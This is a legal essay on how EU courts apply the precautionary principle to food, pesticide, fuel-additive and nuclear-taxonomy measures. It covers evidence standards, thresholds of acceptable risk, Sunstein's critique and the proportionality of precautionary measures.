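The courts are stricter when legislation requires consultation. More recently, the General Court annulled rules on how long businesses may keep fish at a stiffening temperature, because the Commission had not consulted the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food. According to Chambers' *Food hygiene for fish*, the Commission said that it was only clarifying existing law. The judges found that it had created new obligations affecting public health, and that a letter from EFSA could not make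 up for the failure to consult it.

### No victims yet, and no way back

Pfizer also argued that resistance would do little damage even if it spread from animals to people. It said that Danish hospitals had treated their infections successfully, that doctors could turn to new antibiotics, and that the bacteria mostly endangered patients with weak immune systems. The court rejected these arguments. Resistance had appeared worldwide, and the institutions had to assess the risk for the whole EU, not just Denmark (paragraphs 327 and 329). They were entitled to preserve as many antibiotics as possible (paragraph 338) and to protect the most vulnerable patients (paragraph 340). It did not matter that doctors still made little use of streptogramins (paragraph 335).

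In paragraph 334 the court called resistance "a virtually irreversible phenomenon" with significant long-term effects on public health. This weakens SCAN's advice to keep monitoring, because monitoring protects people if an authority can reverse the damage it detects. If farm bacteria had already passed their resistance to bacteria in hospitals, a ban would have come too late to restore the drugs' effectiveness. So even someone who trusted SCAN's forecast for the next few years had reason to worry that resistance might be building up undetected.

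Irreversibility made the possible consequences of waiting worse but did not make transfer more likely, so the institutions still needed evidence of a link between farm use and resistance in people. The court found that evidence mainly in three scientific studies (paragraphs 365 to 368). Pfizer objected that none of them settled the question. The court answered that the institutions did not have to wait for more research (paragraphs 381 and 382), because the precautionary principle would have no purpose if authorities could act only after harm had occurred (paragraph 386). It found no manifest error of assessment (paragraph 387).

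The lack of demonstrated human harm therefore did not decide the case, but the judges had more than theory to rely on. Patients in France had already caught streptogramin-resistant infections, and researchers had found the same resistance gene in bacteria from these patients and from farms. However, nobody had shown that the resistance had come from the animals.

### Later measures that had enough support

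The Court of Justice applied a similar standard to pesticides in Gowan, decided in December 2010. The Commission had approved fenarimol, a fungicide that might interfere with hormones, for only 18 months and a short list of crops. Gowan, its manufacturer, objected that the United Kingdom, which had evaluated the substance for the EU, favoured approval. The Court upheld the restrictions. There were specific toxicological concerns about fenarimol itself. Scientists were still working through the OECD to agree on methods for testing hormone disruption, and the Court did not hold the lack of a reliable test against the Commission.

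Bayer CropScience concerned three neonicotinoid insecticides. In 2013 the Commission prohibited many of their uses on crops that attract bees. EFSA had identified high acute risks to bees from some uses, such as dust that drifts from treated seed, but had also reported many gaps in the data. Bayer argued that the new knowledge was too limited to reopen the approvals and that the Commission should have waited for EFSA's updated testing guidance. The General Court rejected the challenge in 2018, and the Court of Justice dismissed Bayer's appeal in May 2021.

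The Commission had also restricted spraying these insecticides on leaves, although EFSA had not yet evaluated that use. It reasoned that the chemicals spread through the whole plant, so bees would be exposed to them in pollen and nectar however farmers applied them. The EU courts accepted this reasoning. As with bacitracin zinc, evidence about one case supported action on another because a known mechanism connected them.

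### Measures that fell short

Two months after Pfizer, the same court reached the opposite result in Artegodan. The Commission had ordered member states to withdraw several amphetamine-like slimming drugs from the market in 2000. It had reviewed them in 1996 and left them on sale with stricter instructions for use. The experts' view of the risks had not changed between the two reviews, but they had adopted a stricter test of whether slimming drugs work, based on lasting weight loss, and the drugs failed it. The court held that an authority may withdraw a medicine on the basis of serious doubts, without resolving the scientific uncertainty, but that the doubts must come from new data or information, and it found none in this case. This was a secondary ground, because the court had already found that the Commission lacked the power to act. The Court of Justice upheld the result in 2003 on the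 question of power alone.

Artegodan looks stricter than Pfizer, partly because the underlying legislation differed. The feed directive expressly allowed a member state to act on a reassessment of existing information, whereas under the medicines rules, as the court read them, such a reassessment was not enough.

In *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia*, decided in September 2003, nobody had linked the alleged danger to any evidence of harm. Italy had suspended trade in foods made from certain genetically modified maize, which had reached the market by a simplified procedure because they were considered substantially equivalent to ordinary foods. Italy's public health institute had found traces of proteins produced by the inserted genes, but no sign that they endangered consumers, and the EU's Scientific Committee on Food found no detailed grounds for concern in Italy's file. The Court of Justice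 repeated that a purely hypothetical risk cannot justify a precautionary measure and required as complete a risk assessment as the circumstances allowed. It left the Italian court to apply that test. *GM Foods, Risk, Precaution and the Internal Market*, an article on the judgment, raises in its subtitle the question of whether both sides won. Member states kept the right to take precautionary action against approved foods, while the companies obtained a rule that the mere presence of a new protein does not justify such action.

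Two weeks later Denmark lost a case over its refusal to admit foods with added vitamins and minerals unless the population needed the extra nutrients. The Court of Justice accepted that too much of some nutrients can be harmful, that consumers may get them from several foods at once, and that a state may take scientific uncertainty about this into account. But Denmark applied its rule to all such foods without a detailed assessment of what a particular vitamin would do at a particular dose, and the lack of a nutritional need is not evidence of danger. The Netherlands lost the 2004 case that Ferri describes, which concerned a similar policy.

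Fidenato, decided in September 2017, shows that legislation can require stronger evidence than the general standard. Italy had banned the cultivation of an authorised genetically modified maize and prosecuted farmers, among them Giorgio Fidenato, who planted it anyway. Italy relied on studies by two national research bodies, but EFSA found no new evidence in them that supported emergency action. The regulation on genetically modified food allows emergency measures where it is evident that a product is likely to pose a serious risk. The Court of Justice held that a state cannot use the precautionary principle to loosen that requirement. It explained that products covered by this regulation have already gone through a full scientific assessment, whereas the general food rules also cover products that have not. Evidence that would meet the standard in Pfizer may therefore be too weak for an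 emergency ban on a product authorised in this way.

### Improbable or merely unsupported

In ordinary speech, a "hypothetical" danger can be either very unlikely or made up. A company challenging a precautionary measure will want the word to cover both. The distinction matters a great deal for rare catastrophes, because a regulator may have good evidence of a danger that will probably never materialise.

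An estimate of a harm's probability can be low but well supported by evidence, or high but unsupported. Engineers may calculate from decades of equipment failures that a certain reactor has a one in 100,000 chance of melting down in a given year. A campaigner, on the other hand, might claim that a new sweetener has an even chance of causing dementia, with no experiment, patient data or plausible mechanism to support the claim.

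In the virginiamycin case, researchers could have respectable evidence for every step in the chain and the final harm could still be unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that the first two steps were certain, that resistance had a one in ten chance of passing to people on a harmful scale, and that, if it did, there was a one in ten chance that doctors would need streptogramins and find them useless. The chance of the whole chain would be one in a hundred.

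The wording of the judgment clearly suggests that the test is how well science supports the existence of a risk, rather than how probable the harm is. In paragraphs 143 and 146 the court defined the forbidden approach by its lack of scientific verification, and in paragraph 144 it asked what the data support. It did not say there how likely the harm must be. Pfizer had asked the court to require a probable risk and to disregard minute ones, but the court addressed only the argument about zero risk. Probability was relevant at a different stage, where the court left the authority to decide what level of risk society should accept (paragraph 151).

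The first limit does require a risk to involve some probability of harm, according to paragraph 147 and the court's press release, which appears in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). In Gowan, the Court of Justice allowed precautionary measures where the existence or extent of a risk is uncertain but real harm remains likely should the risk materialise. Read as a whole, the court's sentence concerns how likely real harm is if the risk materialises and sets no minimum for the chance that it will, though a company could cite the word "likely" to argue otherwise.

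The distinction matters even if probability is treated as a degree of belief and a claim with no evidence behind it simply gets a very low one, because two equal probabilities can rest on very different amounts of knowledge. Another year of data will hardly change the reactor estimate, whereas a single experiment might raise an expert's guess of one in 100,000 about a new technology a thousandfold. Provisional measures are useful mainly when an estimate could change like this, because they allow time for the research that might change it. When the estimate is already well supported, there may be no scientific uncertainty left for the precautionary principle to address, and the authority is regulating a known risk.

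In practice, the requirement of supporting evidence will still be hardest to meet for rare disasters, but the cases allow a regulator to rely on laboratory work, animal experiments, a known mechanism or evidence from similar products. The regulator does not need an example of the disaster itself. The Danish vitamin rule failed because Denmark had not connected the danger of overdose, which is real for some vitamins, to the foods it was keeping out.

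## How probability and severity set the level of acceptable risk

People accept many risks that they know to be real, so even strong evidence of a risk does not settle whether an authority should act against it. In Pfizer and Alpharma, the Court of First Instance left it to the EU's political institutions to determine what level of risk society should no longer accept. The court called that level a "critical probability threshold" and made clear that it depends on both the severity and the likelihood of harm to health.

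### A threshold without a number

The court's phrase could mean two separate cut-offs. For example, an authority might act only if the yearly chance of harm exceeds one in a million and the harm would kill more than ten people. Under that rule, it would ignore a one in two million chance of destroying a city. The phrase could also mean a single threshold that combines the two factors, so that the authority tolerates a lower probability as the harm gets worse.

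The second reading fits better with the factors that the court allowed authorities to consider. They may consider how severe and widespread the effects would be, whether they would persist or could be reversed, whether they might be delayed, and how concrete the risk looks in light of the available science. Authorities make this assessment case by case, and they would have little need for these factors if they applied two fixed cut-offs.

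The court referred to a probability threshold but did not require a numerical estimate. It upheld the virginiamycin ban even though the Council's scientific advisers had said that nobody had yet measured how much resistance passed from livestock to people. Without that measurement, the Council could not have calculated the probability of harm.

This makes it difficult for a company to show that an authority has misapplied its own threshold. However, the court said in Alpharma that institutions may publish guidelines on how they will use their discretion, and that judges then examine whether a measure is consistent with them (paragraph 140). A regulator that published numerical thresholds would therefore give companies a standard to use against it in court.

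### Why scientists do not set it

The court's reason was that scientific experts do not answer to voters, which was also its reason for letting the Council depart from its advisers' opinion. Weimer and Pisani see the court as protecting political discretion within legal limits. A microbiologist may be able to estimate how many patients will catch a resistant infection, but cannot determine from microbiology how many infections are acceptable in exchange for cheaper meat. Farmers benefited from virginiamycin while hospital patients bore the possible harm, and whoever weighs one group's interests against another's should be answerable to both.

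Experts can easily make part of the political decision without meaning to. When the committee wrote that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, it was making a forecast, but readers could also take it as advice that the danger was tolerable. Words such as "low" and "negligible" can be read in both ways too, and the European Food Safety Authority acknowledged in 2012 that verbal descriptions of probability are inherently ambiguous. Advisers would keep their role more separate from the minister's by giving a range of probabilities, say between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, and explaining why it is so wide. The minister could then decide whether the probability is low enough.

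### Why the threshold cannot be zero

An authority may set a very strict threshold for acceptable risk, but it may not set it at zero, because no product could pass. The Treaty requires a high level of health protection, which the court said need not be the highest technically possible.

An authority may still eliminate a particular risk. The Council ended any further risk from the use of virginiamycin in feed by banning it, and the court upheld the ban. But the Council first needed evidence of a risk, and then had to judge that risk unacceptable.

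Officials may be especially tempted to adopt a zero-risk standard for catastrophes. If an official regards the collapse of civilisation as infinitely bad, even a one in a trillion chance of it is an infinite expected loss, so any safeguard would seem justified, however burdensome. Research could not change that conclusion, because it can never show that the probability is exactly zero. The EU courts have not considered this argument, but it is hard to see how they could accept it after rejecting zero risk. An authority can treat a catastrophe as enormously bad, but it must still state what probability it would tolerate.

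### Whether graver harm lowers the bar

The antibiotics judgments allow an authority to find a risk unacceptable at a lower probability when the possible harm is more severe. The court did not state this as a rule, but it is a fairly safe inference from the factors it listed. The court also did not say how much lower the acceptable probability should be when the possible harm is ten times greater.

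Severity can also affect how long an authority has to study a problem before acting. The court held that an authority may act without a full risk assessment, at very short notice if necessary, when measures appear essential given the level of risk it considers unacceptable. But the bar on measures based on purely hypothetical risks has no exception for very large risks, so a regulator with no data cannot justify a measure by the severity of the possible harm alone.

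In the decided cases, the courts did not have to decide whether an extreme harm could justify action when the evidence showed that it was very unlikely. In the beef case, the judges relied on the seriousness of the risk, but there were also ten patients, and an expert committee considered BSE the most likely cause of their illness. In Pfizer, the judges stressed that resistance was virtually irreversible, but several studies also suggested a link between farms and hospitals.

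The judge who came closest to relying on severity alone was the president of the Court of First Instance, who in June 1999 refused to suspend the feed antibiotic bans while Pfizer's and Alpharma's cases were pending. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Orders of the President of the Court of First Instance* (1999), a press release on the decision, summarised it as a ruling that economic interests cannot outweigh the need to protect public health. The president considered it enough that the risk could not be excluded and that its consequences would be very serious, a lower standard than the adequate scientific support the court required in 2002. But a judge asked to suspend a measure decides which mistake would do more damage before the final judgment, not whether the measure is lawful.

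Commentators often link the precautionary principle to grave harm. Garnett and Parsons, for instance, describe it as a basis for action against potentially severe or irreversible harm when uncertainty prevents a full risk or cost-benefit analysis. The Rio Declaration likewise covers only serious or irreversible damage. The EU's food regulation, however, refers simply to harmful effects on health, so in EU food law the principle can apply to quite modest harms, and severity mainly influences where the authority sets its threshold for acceptable risk. Leonelli argues in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* that the Court has followed a quantitative threshold approach when challengers attack regulatory acts as too lax.

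### Two risks with the same expected loss

Suppose an authority has enough money to remove one of two hazards. The first will certainly kill 100 people. The second has a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing 10 million people, and otherwise kills nobody. Multiplying probability by deaths gives the same expected loss for both:

- 1 × 100 = 100 deaths
- 0.00001 × 10,000,000 = 100 deaths

An authority that ranks risks by probability multiplied by severity would be indifferent between preventing 100 certain deaths and removing a 1 in 100,000 chance of 10 million deaths. Some people would instead save the 100, because money spent on the second hazard has a 99,999 in 100,000 chance of saving nobody. Others would pay much more to avoid any chance of losing 10 million people at once.

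An authority can express these attitudes by scoring each hazard as p × Nᵃ, where p is the probability, N is the number of deaths, and the exponent a is higher the more the authority dislikes large disasters. If a is 1, the score is the expected loss. If a is 1.2, the first hazard scores about 250 and the second about 2,500, so the second is ten times worse. If a is 0.8, the first scores about 40 and the second about 4, so the second is a tenth as bad. Experiments cannot determine the right exponent, yet a small change in it can matter as much as a tenfold error in the probability.

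Governments have sometimes chosen an exponent. The Netherlands long used a guideline for hazardous industrial sites under which an accident with ten times as many deaths had to be a hundred times less likely. This corresponds to an exponent of 2, which would make the second hazard 100,000 times worse than the first.

EU case law neither requires nor forbids any of these rankings. In the antibiotics cases, the court called risk a function of probability without saying which function. The food regulation does much the same, and the AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity without saying how to combine them. The court's list of factors lets an authority depart from expected deaths, because it includes reversibility and delay, which a death count leaves out. But the court said only that authorities *may* consider these factors, so it did not rule out simply multiplying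 probability by severity.

An authority that treats the second hazard as worse would still have to give its reasons. It might say that 10 million deaths would overwhelm hospitals and disrupt food supplies, killing many more people. In that case the two expected losses are not equal, and the authority should ask its experts to estimate the additional deaths. Or it might doubt the probability of 1 in 100,000. If the true probability could be as high as 1 in 1,000, the expected loss could be up to 10,000 deaths, and the authority should explain why the estimate is so unreliable and what research would improve it.

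The authority might also accept the figures but hold that society should spend more to avoid a disaster from which it might not recover. That is a political judgment about acceptable risk, which EU judges review only for manifest error. The authority would be wise to state this judgment openly, because otherwise it may seem to be disputing its scientists' estimate without evidence, which is much harder to defend. It should also expect a company to ask why it accepts similar dangers from other products.

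The authority would need the precautionary principle only if its experts disagreed on the 1-in-100,000 figure or could not produce an estimate. Otherwise both hazards would be known risks.

### Reactor accidents in Austria v Commission

Of the cases the EU courts have decided, *Austria v Commission* comes closest to addressing the risk of a rare catastrophe. The General Court decided it on 10 September 2025. The case concerned the EU taxonomy, which defines for investors which economic activities count as environmentally sustainable. To qualify, an activity must contribute substantially to an environmental objective without significantly harming any other. In 2022 the Commission added certain nuclear and gas activities, subject to conditions. Austria, supported by Luxembourg, sued to annul the addition, while nine member states, including France, supported the Commission.

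In its pleas, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2023), Austria argued that the Commission had breached both the taxonomy regulation and the precautionary principle. It said the Commission had fallen short of the required level of protection and standard of proof by failing to recognise the risks of severe reactor accidents and high-level radioactive waste. It also said the Commission had not ruled out, with sufficient certainty, significant harm to the EU's aim of adapting to climate change.

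The General Court dismissed the whole action. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Austria's action against the inclusion of nuclear energy and fossil gas* (2025), the judges found that the Commission had taken sufficient account of the risks from serious reactor accidents, radioactive waste and the normal operation of nuclear plants. The Commission did not have to require more protection than the existing rules, which Linklaters' *EU General Court upholds Commission's classification of nuclear energy* identifies as those under Euratom, the separate European treaty framework for nuclear energy. The Commission also did not have to consider armed conflict, sabotage or the misuse of nuclear technology, which it had not considered for other ways of generating energy either.

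The court called Austria's arguments about the effects of droughts and other climate hazards on nuclear power "too speculative", but it did not dismiss the risk of a serious reactor accident in that way. Droughts are far more common than meltdowns, so "speculative" can hardly have meant improbable. *République d'Autriche c. Commission* (2026), a note on the case by the French environmental group Notre Affaire à Tous, lists the drought argument (paragraph 401) among those the court thought Austria had not substantiated. This is consistent with the distinction in Pfizer between a risk that is unlikely and one that lacks scientific support.

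The judgment gives less guidance on how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. The judges reviewed whether the Commission had taken enough account of reactor accidents, and left it to the Commission to decide whether to tolerate the risk. They held that it was not required to go beyond existing safety rules, but did not hold that it was forbidden to. The taxonomy affects how investors may describe their investments, while other laws govern whether anyone may build or run a reactor. A court might look more closely at accident risks if the Commission were licensing a reactor.

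Notre Affaire à Tous criticised the ruling as very protective of the Commission, because it treated much of Austria's scientific evidence as a mere difference of opinion within the Commission's discretion. EREF (2025), a European federation of renewable energy producers, accused the court of disregarding the precautionary principle.

Vindobona's *Austria Appeals Against Taxonomy Ruling* reported in November 2025 that Austria had appealed, so the General Court's ruling may not be final. According to Vienna.at's *Gas and Nuclear Power Classified as Sustainable*, Austria's main arguments are that the General Court applied the wrong standard of review, that the Commission broke procedural rules, and that it decided fundamental policy questions that the Treaty does not let it decide. The first argument matters most for other precautionary cases, because if the Court of Justice agrees, regulators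 may have to justify their tolerance of rare accidents in more detail.

### Sunstein's objection

In the taxonomy case, the Commission argued that nuclear plants emit almost no greenhouse gases and that no other low-carbon source could yet meet demand continuously and on a sufficient scale. Austria replied that nuclear investment would slow the growth of renewables, but the court deferred to the Commission, which had research suggesting the opposite. Each side could present its preference as the cautious one, because excluding nuclear power could make climate change worse if the Commission was right, whereas if Austria was right, including it could do so and would also add the danger of accidents.

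In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to a strong precautionary principle, under which regulators must act against any possible threat to health, safety or the environment, even when the evidence is weak and the cost is high. Sunstein argues that this principle forbids both action and inaction, because regulation nearly always creates some risks while reducing others. For example, strict testing of medicines protects patients from dangerous drugs but makes other patients wait for drugs that would have saved them. A regulator who had to avoid every possible harm could neither approve a medicine quickly nor delay it.

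Sunstein argues that people think the precautionary principle gives clear advice because they notice only some of the risks. A recent disaster comes easily to mind, while the patients who died waiting for a medicine are mostly anonymous. People also tend to feel a loss more keenly than a missed gain of the same size, so they notice a new danger more than a benefit they never received.

In place of the strong principle, Sunstein proposed a narrower anti-catastrophe principle for cases where an outcome could be catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability. The regulator compares the worst plausible outcome of each option and favours the one whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule decision theorists call maximin. Sunstein says the regulator should still consider the cost, look for the cheapest effective safeguard and ask who will bear the burden.

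Suppose a regulator must decide whether to allow a new laboratory technique. The worst outcome of allowing it is an engineered epidemic that kills 10 million people, and the worst outcome of banning it is the loss of a treatment that would have saved 50,000. The anti-catastrophe principle favours the ban. But if the technique might also produce the only vaccine against a natural epidemic that could kill 10 million, both options have the same worst outcome and the principle favours neither. It therefore solves Sunstein's problem only when most of the catastrophic risk comes from one option.

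The original principle is meant for unknown probabilities, so it also does not settle the choice between 100 certain deaths and a known 1-in-100,000 chance of 10 million deaths. When probabilities are known, Sunstein starts from expected loss. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007), he adds that regulators may reasonably pay more than the expected loss to prevent very large disasters, partly because the social damage can grow faster than the number of victims. An EU authority could use either idea to set its acceptable level of risk, provided it had scientific support for the risk of catastrophe.

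### Whether the EU version escapes

The objection that the precautionary principle forbids everything largely does not apply to the EU version, which normally permits authorities to act without requiring them to. Under the food regulation, authorities *may* adopt provisional measures, and the court in Pfizer said that the institutions were entitled to act. Authorities would be in an impossible position if they had to both ban a product and leave it on the market, but the EU version normally lets them choose. Sunstein also does not object to weaker versions of the principle, which say only that a lack of decisive proof is not a good reason to refuse to regulate.

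But the principle only permits action and does not determine which option an authority should choose. An authority could use it to restrict nuclear power because of accidents or to promote nuclear power because of climate change, and the judges might well uphold both decisions. The authority has to choose on other grounds, such as its own threshold of acceptable risk, the proportionality test, or the Treaty's instruction to consider the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting in environmental policy. Permission alone also doesn't correct the bias that Sunstein describes. A regulator worried about one vivid danger can study it thoroughly and barely consider the dangers its own measure would create.

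Where legislation requires precaution, an authority cannot answer Sunstein by saying that precaution is optional. Austria argued that EU law imposed such a duty, obliging the Commission to exclude an activity unless it could rule out significant harm. An authority under a duty of this kind may face serious and uncertain harm whichever way it decides.

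## What makes a precautionary measure proportionate

An authority that has good evidence of a risk and finds it unacceptable still has to choose a response. The principle of proportionality limits that choice, but uncertainty makes each step of the test harder to apply. If a danger may not exist, nobody can be sure that a measure will prevent it. A ban is hard to compare with a milder safeguard when nobody knows how well the safeguard works. The disadvantages of a measure are also usually easier to prove than its benefits.

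### The Commission's guidelines of 2000

The European Commission set out six requirements for precautionary measures in its 2000 communication. The first, proportionality, means matching the measure to the chosen level of protection. The Commission rejected zero risk as an aim and said that a total ban may be excessive in one case and the only possible response in another. Authorities should consider milder options that protect people equally well, such as tighter controls or provisional limits. They should also consider harm that might not appear for ten or twenty years, because slow effects are hard to prove and are often the reason for acting on precaution.

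Non-discrimination and consistency overlap. Non-discrimination means that an authority must treat comparable situations alike, while for consistency its precautionary measures should resemble those it has already taken in similar fields where the science is complete.

The Commission also required authorities to examine the benefits and costs of both acting and not acting. The examination should include an economic analysis where one is appropriate and feasible. However, a society may decide to pay more to protect health or the environment, and health should carry greater weight than economic considerations.

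The last two requirements concern what happens after the authority acts. It must review its measures in light of new scientific data, and it may decide who has to produce that data. Companies already have to show that products needing authorisation before sale, such as medicines and pesticides, are safe. For other products, the Commission thought authorities could place this burden on the producer case by case, but not as a general rule.

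The communication is only guidance, but it has some legal force against the Commission because, as the Court of First Instance held in Alpharma, judges check whether an institution has followed its own published guidelines. They have enforced some of its requirements more than others. Syngenta, one of the companies that challenged the 2013 restrictions on neonicotinoids, complained that the Commission had been inconsistent in approving another insecticide, chlorantraniliprole, without applying the scientific opinion on bees that it had used against Syngenta's product. The General Court called the guidance on consistency "very general, even vague" and rejected the complaint. The other insecticide had come through an ordinary application under older rules, and one example would not have proved a general practice. The requirement to examine costs and benefits has had more effect, as BASF's case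 over the insecticide fipronil shows.

### Suitability when the danger may not exist

Courts ask whether a precautionary measure reduces exposure to the suspected cause of harm, because they cannot determine whether it will prevent the harm while the science is disputed. This test is much easier to pass than one requiring proof of prevention.

The Court of Justice's *Afton Chemical Limited v Secretary of State for Transport* (2010) concerned MMT, a manganese compound that raises the octane rating of petrol. In 2009 the European Parliament and the Council limited it to 6 milligrams of manganese per litre of fuel from 2011 and 2 milligrams from 2014, because they feared it might harm people's health and damage engines and emission controls. Afton, which sold MMT, argued that the limits were so strict that they amounted to a ban. In a single sentence, the Court found the limits suitable because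 they reduced the quantity of a substance that might damage health. The limits would pass this test even if MMT turned out to be harmless and they had protected nobody's health.

A measure can be proportionate even if it does not address the main cause of a problem. Pfizer argued that doctors' overuse of antibiotics contributed more to resistance than farming did. The court nevertheless upheld the ban on virginiamycin in feed, because action against a smaller cause can still reduce the harm.

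A measure is harder to defend if it may create a danger of its own. Bayer and Syngenta argued that farmers who could no longer use neonicotinoids would spray older insecticides at higher doses, which might be worse for bees. The General Court agreed that the Commission had to expect some farmers to switch. But the study the companies relied on dealt mainly with economic losses and did not examine how the replacements would affect bees. The judges also noted that member states could grant exemptions of up to 120 days where farmers had no alternative. Germany, France, Italy and Slovenia had already suspended some uses for several years without reporting environmental damage.

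Syngenta replied that "if one does not look one will not find". The criticism was fair, because a government that has not studied a ban's effects has nothing to report. The court still let the Commission infer no significant harm from the governments' silence. The Commission could therefore act on an unconfirmed danger from neonicotinoids, while the companies lost partly because they had not documented the danger from the alternatives. This makes it easier for a regulator to neglect the risks its own measure creates, which was Sunstein's concern about precaution.

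### Why "equally effective" is hard to show

The necessity test requires an authority to choose the least onerous of the measures that would achieve its aim. Uncertainty tends to favour bans, because preventing all exposure to a substance works however poisonous it is. A limit or a filter is adequate only if the remaining exposure is safe, and scientists often do not know whether it is.

Suppose an authority will accept a yearly chance of disaster of up to one in a million. Experts estimate that a product's yearly chance of causing a disaster is between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, and its maker offers a safeguard that removes between 90% and 99.9% of the risk. The remaining chance could be as low as one in 100 million, far below the threshold, or as high as one in 10,000, a hundred times the threshold. The safeguard may well reduce the risk enough, but the authority cannot know whether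 it will, whereas a ban clearly would.

The company can strengthen its case without settling how dangerous the product is. If tests showed that the safeguard removes at least 99.99% of the risk, even the worst estimate would fall to one in 10 million, and the authority would struggle to explain why it needed a ban. British beef exports similarly resumed once the UK could trace its cattle, although scientists still had much to learn about BSE. The company's argument works only if the authority has stated what risk it will accept.

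In Pfizer, one alternative to the ban was to wait for research already under way. Waiting would have been much cheaper for the company, but it might not have protected patients as well, since the court regarded antibiotic resistance as virtually irreversible.

As more concrete alternatives, Bayer and Syngenta suggested monitoring, compulsory labels and instructions, and deflectors on sowing machines to keep insecticide dust away from bees. The General Court rejected monitoring as a substitute because it gathers information about a risk without preventing it. Italian research had found that some of the finest dust escaped through filters. EFSA could not say how well deflectors worked or rule out that bees would still be significantly exposed. Deflectors also would not have reduced exposure to insecticide in pollen and nectar. The Commission did not have to prove that these devices would fail,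 so doubts about their effectiveness counted against the companies.

The court went further on amateur gardeners, whom the Commission had barred from using the three insecticides at all. Bayer cited a survey showing that 34% of people read pesticide labels only sometimes or never, and the judges accepted this as a reason not to rely on instructions. They even upheld the ban on indoor use by amateurs because some might use the products outside, though they admitted that bees were unlikely to be at risk if people followed the instructions. They reasoned that a complete ban is more certain to work than a rule that depends on users' consciences. But a ban is more certain to work than almost any safety rule that people can break, so this argument is convincing only where misuse is reasonably likely and would cause serious harm.

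The Commission still let professional growers use the insecticides in greenhouses, for example, and spray many crops after flowering. These exceptions made the restrictions easier to defend because they showed that the Commission had distinguished between uses that exposed bees and uses that largely did not.

### How Afton lost on the level of the limit

Afton also objected that no scientific evidence supported the limits of 6 and 2 milligrams. The Court of Justice replied that nobody could have the precise information needed to calculate an adequate limit, because the nature of the possible harm was uncertain. A regulator can therefore set a limit without showing that a slightly higher one would be dangerous.

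Taken alone, this reasoning would support almost any limit, including one so low that it amounted to a ban. But the Court also relied on other features of the law. The Parliament's environment committee had wanted to ban MMT, whereas the final law only limited it, in two stages. Scientists had found it difficult or impossible to develop a way of testing the additive's effects. The law required the Commission to develop one and report by the end of 2012, and it allowed the limits to be revised in light of the results. The Court held that temporary limits of this kind did not go beyond what was necessary.

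The same law required petrol stations to label any fuel that contained metallic additives. The Court treated the label as serving a separate aim, rather than as a less onerous alternative to the limits. Many car makers advised against such fuel, and using it could invalidate a vehicle's warranty, so drivers needed to know what they were buying. The limits alone could not achieve this aim because they applied only to MMT. Afton said the label, too, would amount to a ban in practice. The Court saw no significant extra burden, because less than 0.1% of fuel sold in the EU contained such additives.

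Afton's complaint of unequal treatment also failed. The law set no limit for other manganese additives, but Afton had not disproved the institutions' claim that nobody used or imported them in the EU. The legislature did not have to regulate a product that was absent from the market merely because it might be just as dangerous.

### How much weight losses carry

In Pfizer, the court described cost-benefit analysis as a particular expression of proportionality in cases about managing risk, but it did not require the monetary benefits to exceed the costs. It held that protecting public health takes precedence over economic considerations and can justify substantial losses for some businesses, much as the Court of Justice had said about the hormone ban in Fedesa. It also found that farmers could raise animals without antibiotic growth promoters, even if the alternatives cost them and their customers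 more.

The interests in Afton were easier to balance because the commercial stakes were small. Afton's EU sales in 2008 were less than 0.5% of worldwide sales of the fuel additive MMT. Only a few EU countries bought it, and Germany had already banned it. The Court did not say what it would have decided if the limits had destroyed a large industry.

The evidence on the other side was also thin. Advocate General Kokott (2010), in *Afton Chemical Limited v Secretary of State for Transport*, pointed out that the Commission had expressly declined to assess MMT's health risks when it prepared the proposal. The Court acknowledged that no public or independent body had assessed them either. The car industry and MMT producers had each supplied studies, and the conclusions depended on which industry had carried them out. The Commission's impact assessment had not recommended any limit, but the Court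 held that the assessment did not bind the Parliament or the Council.

### Two insecticide judgments on the same day

On 17 May 2018 the General Court ruled on restrictions the Commission had imposed on four insecticides to protect bees. Bayer and Syngenta lost their challenge over the three neonicotinoids, and Syngenta also lost its claim for at least €367.9 million in compensation. BASF, which made the fourth insecticide, fipronil, won most of its case.

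The Commission had placed similar restrictions on fipronil, confining its use mainly to greenhouses and to the seeds of a few vegetables harvested before flowering. According to the General Court of the European Union's *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018), a press release on the judgments, the Commission had never compared the consequences of acting with those of not acting for the various interests involved. The court held that this failure breached the precautionary principle itself, and annulled the restrictions on use. It did not annul a related ban on selling and using treated seeds, because BASF did not sell such seeds and so could not challenge the ban.

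Bayer and Syngenta made the same complaint about the neonicotinoids, but in their case the Commission could produce a note of 21 January 2013 in which its officials asked the responsible commissioner to approve the proposed measures. An annex gave the main findings of a study the companies had commissioned, including the expected effects of a ban on the economy, jobs and the environment. It also recorded that environmental groups wanted a total ban and that a study for the European Parliament had recommended one. The officials admitted in the note that they had no complete overview of the alternative products available to farmers.

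The General Court found this sufficient. It read the 2000 guidelines as requiring neither a formal report nor a precise calculation. The Commission only had to identify the positive and negative effects of acting and of not acting, economic and otherwise, and take them into account. The judges explained that precise figures are usually impossible in precautionary cases because they depend on unknowns, and an authority that knew all the consequences would not need the precautionary principle.

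The difference between winning and losing was therefore very small. The Commission had to show that it had considered the costs, but not that it had estimated them well or that the benefits outweighed them. Its task was easier because the companies had already paid for a study of their likely losses. Detailed figures from a company may persuade a regulator to choose a milder measure, but they may also give the regulator the evidence it needs in court.

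An authority can also repair this kind of breach easily. If a court annuls a measure because the authority failed to assess its costs, the authority can normally carry out the assessment and adopt much the same restrictions again, provided the scientific evidence still supports them. The duty to assess costs still has some value for companies, because an authority that has to examine them before acting may notice a cheaper option.

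It is less clear how far the BASF ruling extends beyond the Commission, whose own guidelines contain the requirement. In Afton, the Parliament and the Council went well beyond the Commission's impact assessment and still won. They had to show that they had considered all the relevant facts, and they could point to a workshop on MMT at which Afton had spoken. A legislature must therefore inform itself too, but the Court did not require it to produce its own cost-benefit assessment.

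### How long "provisional" can last

In its 2000 guidelines, the Commission tied the word "provisional" to the state of knowledge rather than to a short duration. Measures may continue while the data remain inadequate and the risk remains too high for society to accept. If research makes no progress, a provisional measure can in principle last indefinitely.

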